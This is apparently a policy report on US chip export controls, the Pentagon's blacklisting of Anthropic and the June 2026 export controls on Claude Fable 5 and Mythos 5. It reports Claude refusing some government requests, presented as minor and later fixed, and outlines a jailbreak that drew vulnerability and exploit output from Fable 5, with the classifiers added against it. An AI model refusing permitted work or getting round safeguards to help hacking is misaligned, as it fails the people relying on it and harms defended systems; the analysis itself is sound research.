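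A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or have a parent company, in China or certain other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, and linked data centres count together. A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

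The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned buyers there if the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. The restriction mainly affects Chinese laboratories and foreign data-centre operators, and some American companies might gain from it.

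The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system. Morrison Foerster points out that for the next eighteen months, companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

### The defence bill in December 2026

As of 4 December 2026, Congress was close to writing stricter controls into law. Three measures were due to go into the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200. It would also cover remote use and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from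 the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

Chow (2026) reported the move in July to put the three measures into the defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate's armed services committee had passed their versions of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate banking committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and expected the text of the package within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures seem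 to have a good chance of becoming law.

Nvidia has fought such measures before. In 2025, with White House support, it successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, and now said it supported the bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that as recently as September, the two companies were asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions.

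Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) quoted lawmakers and advocates who thought the measures were more likely to pass after allegations that Nvidia's Huang had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent.

Chipmakers lobbied for the tax credit and against the controls. This fits the prediction that firms resist measures in proportion to the profits at stake, but it is only a weak test of the economic models, since almost any theory of business would predict the same.

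### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best-known study of these costs, *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), provides early evidence, mostly from before the AI boom. This working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, revised in February 2025, examines American companies with a customer on one of the lists on which the Commerce Department names individual Chinese organisations. It compares each one with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customer, from three years before the listing to three years after it. The main financial sample covers 655 companies between 2007 and 2022, of which 126 had a listed customer.

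Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% relative to the comparison group, and employment by 6.6%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Capital spending did not change significantly. A separate analysis of share prices found that the affected suppliers lost 2.5% of their value, beyond normal market movements, in the 20 days after a listing. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion for all 156 in the sample.

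The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not on any list, possibly because they feared these customers would resell to listed firms or be listed themselves. Three years later, they had not found replacements in the United States or allied countries. The listed Chinese firms adapted better. They found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Huawei and others could not buy some American chipmaking technology, but Chinese firms kept buying ASML's machines for years until the Dutch government restricted their sale. The MATCH Act is meant to stop Chinese firms from turning to suppliers outside the United States in this way.

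These results don't transfer easily to AI chips. The study covers restrictions on named customers, while the October 2022 rules restrict whole categories of product, and its financial data end just as those rules begin. Many of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery and, unlike Nvidia, had no other buyers waiting. *Collateral Damage*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the New York Fed paper the only prominent study at the time that had put numbers on the domestic costs.

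Crosignani and colleagues suggest that controls may need to be paired with policies that stimulate domestic demand for the restricted products, and they see the CHIPS Act as consistent with that. The match is imperfect because a grant for a new factory creates demand for chipmaking equipment but not for Nvidia's chips. It only gives Nvidia another place to have them made.

### Do lost sales weaken research?

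Chipmakers argue that sales in China pay for the research that keeps them ahead. If they are right, the controls partly defeat the purpose of the subsidies. The New York Fed paper did not measure research spending, so it cannot show whether they are right.

The largest estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants the government to keep controls minimal. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models a complete loss of the Chinese market, which was worth $77 billion to American chip firms in 2024. The firms spent 17.7% of their revenue on research that year, and ITIF assumes that share would stay the same. On that assumption, losing the market would cut their research spending by about $14 billion a year, out of $56 billion.

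The actual controls are far narrower, as ITIF acknowledges. In its mildest scenario, firms lose 10% of their Chinese revenue and cut research spending by $1.4 billion. The CHIPS Act originally provided $11 billion for research over five years, or $2.2 billion a year. Public money could cover the loss in the mild scenario but would fall far short in the severe one.

A company that loses a market does not have to cut research in proportion to its lost sales. It decides how much to spend on research partly by what its next chip could earn, and it can keep its research going if it has plenty of cash. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 leading chip companies in the two years before and after the October 2022 controls. Spending rose by 68% at companies that the controls affected and by 27% at the others. After the restrictions on Huawei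 in 2019, it had risen by about 30% in both groups.

This difference does not show that export controls are good for research. The AI boom could explain all of it, because the companies affected by the 2022 rules were largely the ones selling into the boom. CSIS suggests this itself, and also mentions the CHIPS Act and similar programmes abroad, which may have encouraged spending by promising support. The way the study selected companies probably adds to the problem. It used the members of a share index in September 2024, after two years in which AI had made some chip firms far more valuable.

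A newer study, the undergraduate thesis *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity* (Compton, 2026), compares affected and unaffected firms more formally. It found no significant effect of the October 2022 controls on research spending or on a measure that includes patents. With so few chip firms to compare, it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

There is little evidence that the controls have reduced research across the industry so far. Nvidia, which had the most to lose, raised its research spending from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, though nobody knows what it would have spent with free access to China. Intel is a more serious concern because it made about 29% of its revenue in China in 2024 and has been short of cash. Losing even a tenth of those sales would cost it around $1.5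 billion a year, so the controls could cancel out a noticeable part of the government's own investment.

The long-term argument is that lost sales will pay for China's chip industry to catch up. In ITIF's scenario of a complete break, Chinese firms pick up only about $9 billion of the $77 billion in the first year, and most of the rest goes to South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union. But ITIF allocates the lost sales in proportion to each country's 2022 market share, which leaves out any faster growth among Chinese chipmakers. That growth seems to be happening in AI chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would reach 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. The controls are one of several causes, since Beijing also pushes its companies to buy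 Chinese chips.

### From chips to safety budgets

Chipmakers spend their research budgets on better chips. Safety investment happens at the laboratories that buy those chips, so subsidies and sales controls can affect that investment only through the price of compute, the position of the laboratories' rivals or government requirements for the hardware.

The subsidies will affect chip prices slowly, if at all. A factory takes years to build, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona plant cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. Much of the public money may therefore go towards covering the difference. Even if prices don't fall, buyers would get a supply that is less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan.

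Export controls can work faster than subsidies. As long as TSMC cannot make enough AI chips for everyone, capacity that Nvidia doesn't use for China is available for other customers, so American laboratories should get more chips or get them sooner. The subsidies and the controls both help these laboratories, even though the controls hurt Nvidia. Neither policy requires the laboratories to do safety work. Whether the extra compute makes them more or less safe depends on the safety-performance trade-off, which is unknown for frontier models.

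The controls also hold back Chinese laboratories. In Jensen and colleagues' model, this helps safety if the American lead is very large, but slowing Chinese laboratories modestly in a close race could make both sides less careful. Competition among American laboratories makes a safety benefit less likely, because an advantage over China doesn't protect any of them from the others.

Frequent policy changes make it even harder to use a lead for safety. A laboratory considering delaying a model's release for three months of extra testing would want to know whether its Chinese rivals will be able to buy H200s, or rent Blackwells in Malaysia, in that time. Since April 2025, it could not have predicted this with any confidence.

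There seems to be no public data showing that an American laboratory delayed a release because the controls gave it time to, or that a Chinese laboratory cut its safety testing because it was short of chips. The studies of revenue and research cover chipmakers, and none examines the effects on a laboratory's safety team.

Location verification is more directly connected to AI safety. Huang acknowledged at the December hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips, through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves. In the usual design for such signals, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the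 network may be busy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade group, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

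Nvidia announced wider export-control programmes on 30 November (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The timing, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, suggests that the threat of a legal requirement had some influence.

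Such tracking could later help governments enforce safety rules or an international agreement on large training runs, because an inspector first has to know where the chips are. Export controls have created demand for a technology that Nvidia had little commercial reason to offer. Spending on this technology would not count as safety investment by a laboratory, however, and chipmakers and data-centre operators would pay most of the cost. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing, so checking a training run would take further tools that none of these measures requires.

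## United States: defence contracts and the exclusion of Anthropic

The federal government supports frontier AI laboratories mostly by buying from them. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In March 2026 it barred Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

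### Contracts, one-dollar software and federal land

The $200 million figures are ceilings, and actual payments may be far lower. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1% of the maximum. There seems to be no public figure for what it paid Anthropic. Even at the ceiling, Anthropic's two-year agreement would have brought in only $100 million a year.

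Security approvals may matter more than the contract money, because competitors without them can't do the same work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance. In June 2025 the government also cleared Claude at the highest security level for unclassified data.

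Civilian agencies pay almost nothing. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for each agency to use ChatGPT or Claude for $1, Google's Gemini for 47 cents and xAI's Grok for 42 cents. At these prices the laboratories are subsidising the government, presumably hoping to charge it more later.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI, in November 2025. All four laboratories signed collaboration agreements with the department that December, but the agreements are not grants. The department also announced $320 million for the programme that month, most of which went to national laboratories and their research partners.

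Data-centre developers get land and faster permits. An executive order of July 2025 speeds up federal approval for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts or cost at least $500 million, and requires the Commerce Department to offer financial support such as loans and grants. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres. These measures directly benefit whoever builds the data centre, often a cloud company rather than the laboratory that trains models there.

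Little of this support seems to depend on a laboratory's safety work, and in Anthropic's case the Pentagon pushed for fewer limits.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still prohibited those two uses.

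Anthropic had different reasons for keeping each restriction. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A better model could change that judgement. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. That objection is about what the law should forbid, so testing the model would not settle it.

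The Pentagon answered that suppliers may not insist on any limit beyond the law. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he told Amodei to accept by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat the company as both dangerous and indispensable.

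Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

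### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts have ruled on the dispute. Section 3252 covers military procurement, while section 4713 applies across the federal government, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California. Challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

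On 26 March Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond before acting, and had applied section 3252 more broadly than its meaning allows.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, refusing on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that limited financial harm to one company did not justify their managing the military's AI purchases during a war. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise it. Courthouse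 News reported that at the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and noted that Congress wrote the law with hostile nations and other bad actors in mind.

The statutes' different wording explains part of the courts' disagreement. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as something "an adversary" may do, while section 4713 refers to "any person", so a court can more easily apply section 4713 to an American company that means no harm. Both definitions still start with sabotage and malicious tampering, and *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to other kinds of threat. The difference in wording does not affect the constitutional claims, on which the two courts contradicted each other after looking at largely the same events.

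Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different measures. One lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Lin's covers Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's broader ban on dealing with Anthropic. She did not require the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it is free to choose its AI suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed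 pro-executive rulings.

### Is a supplier that shapes its model a security risk?

The government argues that a military can't depend on software that might refuse an order. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There was also a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation under way abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt whether Claude would work when needed.

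As an example of what this might mean in practice, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If he remembered the meeting correctly, his objection is easy to understand. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the government, Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a technology the military depends on.

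A more technical worry is that nobody can fully predict what a large model will do. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Testing can reveal many refusals but can't rule out others that appear only in unusual situations, such as war.

The government's claims about tampering were much weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But according to undisputed evidence cited in Lin's order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot read what users type. To change anything, the company would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. The limits on surveillance and weapons existed only in the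 contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

The government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes. That risk applies to every AI supplier, and the lawyers conceded that it was no greater for Claude than for any other opaque model. Their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic in particular.

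The incidents behind that distrust were fairly minor. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version rather than the one built for national security work. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in the overseas operation, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

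Read literally, Hegseth's announcement required even a company that sells boots to the army to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Doubt about whether a product will work is a good reason not to buy it, and could justify keeping it out of systems that contractors build for the military, but it doesn't explain a requirement this broad.

### Was the sanction a response to speech?

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon. To win on this point, the company had to show that its speech, not just the contract dispute, caused the sanction.

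The appeals court majority relied on the order of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk only after he rejected its terms. The majority therefore saw an ordinary contract disagreement and gave little weight to Hegseth's complaints about "sanctimonious rhetoric".

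Lin relied on the government's own explanation, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was using the talks for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public, although the same restrictions had applied for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude.

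One of Lin's arguments seems strained. The government's lawyers said that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and Lin took this as an admission that accepting the government's terms would not have prevented the company's exclusion. But three days before the announcement, Hegseth had offered to let Anthropic avoid exclusion by accepting those terms.

The majority's chronology is good evidence that years of advocacy did not by themselves provoke the Pentagon. But it can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the publicity, because Amodei announced the refusal publicly. Most likely, Anthropic would have escaped the sanction by accepting the clause, and the public argument made the punishment harsher than it would have been after a quiet refusal. Trump's and Hegseth's angry posts, and the ban on unrelated business, are hard to explain otherwise.

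### What the other laboratories accepted

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios had reported a few days earlier that xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard of all lawful use. Google followed in April, according to the technology news site The Information, which described parts of the contract.

| Laboratory | Permitted uses | Limits the laboratory sought or accepted |
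|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lawful uses, with two exceptions (rejected by the Pentagon) | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | The model "should not be used" for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; no right to veto lawful operations |
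| xAI | All lawful uses | None made public |

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Yet OpenAI says it has nearly the same red lines as Anthropic on surveillance and weapons, plus one on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's limit on weapons, however, depends on existing law and the Pentagon's own policy, so the Pentagon could loosen it by changing that policy. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law or the policy changed.

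OpenAI added the explicit wording on surveillance on 2 March, after heavy public criticism of the original deal. This made its position somewhat stricter, even after the government had punished a competitor for strictness, which suggests that customers and employees can still push AI companies towards tighter limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

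OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control over its technical safeguards and involve its own security-cleared staff. These terms seem to give it more continuing influence over a deployed model than Anthropic had. If that influence were the government's main concern, it should have been more worried by OpenAI's arrangement than by Anthropic's. OpenAI did, however, give up the right to prohibit lawful uses.

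Google's contract reportedly goes further and requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. A little over a year earlier, in February 2025, Google had revised its AI principles to remove a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

These agreements are weak evidence for the prediction that laboratories become less careful when a government restricts a rival. xAI accepted its terms before Anthropic was excluded, and OpenAI was already negotiating by then. Competition for the Pentagon's business probably explains their choices better than any change in which laboratory was ahead.

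### Effects on Anthropic

Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and other federal agencies began cutting off Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Anthropic told the court that full enforcement would cost it between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was suing for relief, so it had an incentive to forecast large losses. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her March order had already suspended the harshest measures.

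However, the section 4713 designation remained in force while Anthropic grew, which suggests that the company could survive losing the Pentagon's business as long as other customers were free to stay. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much faster it would have grown without the designation.

The ban's practical scope has been unclear to contractors, and cautious ones may drop Claude even where the law lets them use it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, records that the Justice Department told Lin's court the section 3252 designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. The designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from writing military software with it under a general licence. But Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*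 reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely.

Anthropic kept both of its limits but continued to work with the government in other ways. In April it briefed officials on Claude Mythos, its new model, and offered national security customers free help securing important software. According to news reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use the model.

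Anthropic loosened its safety policy on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. It dropped a promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, citing competition and the lack of regulation. There is no clear evidence that pressure from the Pentagon caused this change.

### Limits on use and technical safety work

The sanction followed a dispute about what a customer may do with a finished model, so it would be too simple to say that the government penalised safety. Such a limit costs a laboratory almost nothing to write, and its main cost is lost sales. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to cut its safety investment, for example by testing its models less. At the February meeting, Hegseth did not say that Claude was unsafe, and he called Anthropic's concerns understandable.

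Anthropic's limit on weapons rested on what it had learned from training and testing Claude. Testing a model is valuable partly because the laboratory can act on bad results, and a laboratory that must permit every lawful use has fewer ways to do so. It could still warn the customer, improve the model or decline the contract, but declining becomes much less attractive if it can also lead to blacklisting.

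Even an unlikely penalty can deter a laboratory if it is large enough. If a laboratory thinks that refusing the Pentagon's terms carries a 10% chance of a designation that would cost it $2 billion, its expected loss is $200 million. That equals the contract's ceiling, and the laboratory would also lose the contract. Lin's ruling reduces this threat because it covers the broadest measures, but a rival can't count on it while the appeals continue.

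A rival could reasonably conclude that it should tie any limits on military use to existing law and negotiate them in private. OpenAI's experience suggests that the Pentagon will accept a lot of technical control if the contract permits use for "all lawful purposes". A rival that wanted firmer limits would have to be ready to lose the Pentagon, and perhaps some contractors, as customers.

The government has sent mixed signals about technical safety work. It complained about hidden behaviour, unexpected refusals and models that nobody can inspect, which are problems that researchers who study how models work are trying to solve. A laboratory that could prove its model had no concealed flaws would have a strong answer to Michael's memo. But the Pentagon kept buying from rivals whose models are just as opaque, so it has not yet given anyone a financial reason to do that research.

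Refusals that a laboratory trains into its model are the most exposed form of technical safety. The appeals court majority treated them as part of the evidence against Anthropic, although it also described them as a way to reduce misuse, such as for biological and nuclear weapons. A rival might respond by building a separate military version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic had done, and leaving its public version unchanged. The public would lose little protection as long as only the military had access to the military version.

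The majority also took much of its description of these restrictions from Anthropic executives, who had explained in detail how the company trains Claude to follow a set of principles. In response, lawyers for other laboratories may advise them to publish less about how they train models to refuse, which would make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

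## United States: the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

Congress has not required developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department achieved much the same result with export controls, which it also uses for advanced chips. Its order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. The department lifted the order 18 days later, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised to give officials staff, compute and early access to future models. The order tied a laboratory's revenue to its safety work more directly than most public measures have.

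### From voluntary vetting to a mandatory order

The White House had tried to limit a release before. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The model could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. According to the article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed adding another 70 organisations. It cited national security, and also objected as a customer rather than a regulator would, because it doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both its existing users and the government.

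Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the Commerce Department signed agreements in early May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main AI testing unit, evaluates frontier models with the companies before release and publishes information about what the models can do.

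The White House abruptly postponed an order on frontier models that President Trump was expected to sign in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June, he signed a nearly identical order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The voluntary early access of up to 30 days applied only to these models, and developers and officials would together choose which trusted partners got them next.

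The same order also offered some support. It directed budget officials to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects software vulnerabilities, and directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. The Commerce Department therefore did not need authorization from the order to impose export controls ten days later.

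Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

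### Why a nationality rule shut off everyone

American export rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, called a "deemed export". The directive therefore covered a French engineer in Boston as well as one in Paris, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An AI company usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Greenberg Traurig points out that many requests also arrive through other companies' software, such as coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. To block only foreigners, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request. The directive took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a system to check this.

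American users lost access to Fable 5 under a rule that did not name them, although they could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Some of these users were defending computer systems. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) noted that the same tools can help both defenders and attackers.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Approving organisations is much easier than checking individuals, but it only works for a product with few customers. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls.

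### The bypass and Anthropic's reply

The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests of older and weaker models on the same tasks. Many found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

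Anthropic was testing its own product and had a lot of money at stake. But anyone with Amazon's report could check the comparison, and the government does not seem to have published a rebuttal. If Anthropic is right, the bypass itself was a weak reason to withdraw the model. Officials might still have worried that one gap in the safeguards meant there were others.

Officials also objected to the company's conduct. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem (James, 2026, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). James also mentions reports that a Chinese group had accessed the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for damaging trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to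 take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Both sides' accounts could be true. Anthropic may have heard about the bypass, judged it minor and declined to act. If so, the government was responding to the refusal as well as to the flaw.

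CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of the original safeguards, which had just led to an export ban. Their opinion may have carried little weight, since the White House had curbed CAISI in the week of Fable 5's release, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

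### What Anthropic spent

Much of Anthropic's known safety work on Fable 5 came before the directive, so the directive cannot have caused it.

| Safety work | Timing | Known scale or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff to work on safeguards | Month before launch | Doubled the number of researchers and engineers |
| Attacks on the safeguards by internal, outside and government testers | Weeks before launch | Thousands of hours |
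| Keeping customer data for 30 days to detect misuse | From launch | Unpopular with some customers |
| New classifier | After the directive | Blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but also more harmless requests |
| Round-the-clock monitoring of reported jailbreaks | Announced 30 June | No figures |
| Staff, compute and early access for government testers | Promised 30 June | No figures |

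A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for signs of misuse. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier interrupts routine coding and debugging more often, so the additional safety also inconveniences customers.

The doubling of the safeguards team may also overstate the increase in Anthropic's total safety investment. Anthropic transferred the added staff from other teams and has not said which ones. If some of them were already working on other kinds of safety, moving them did not add to the total.

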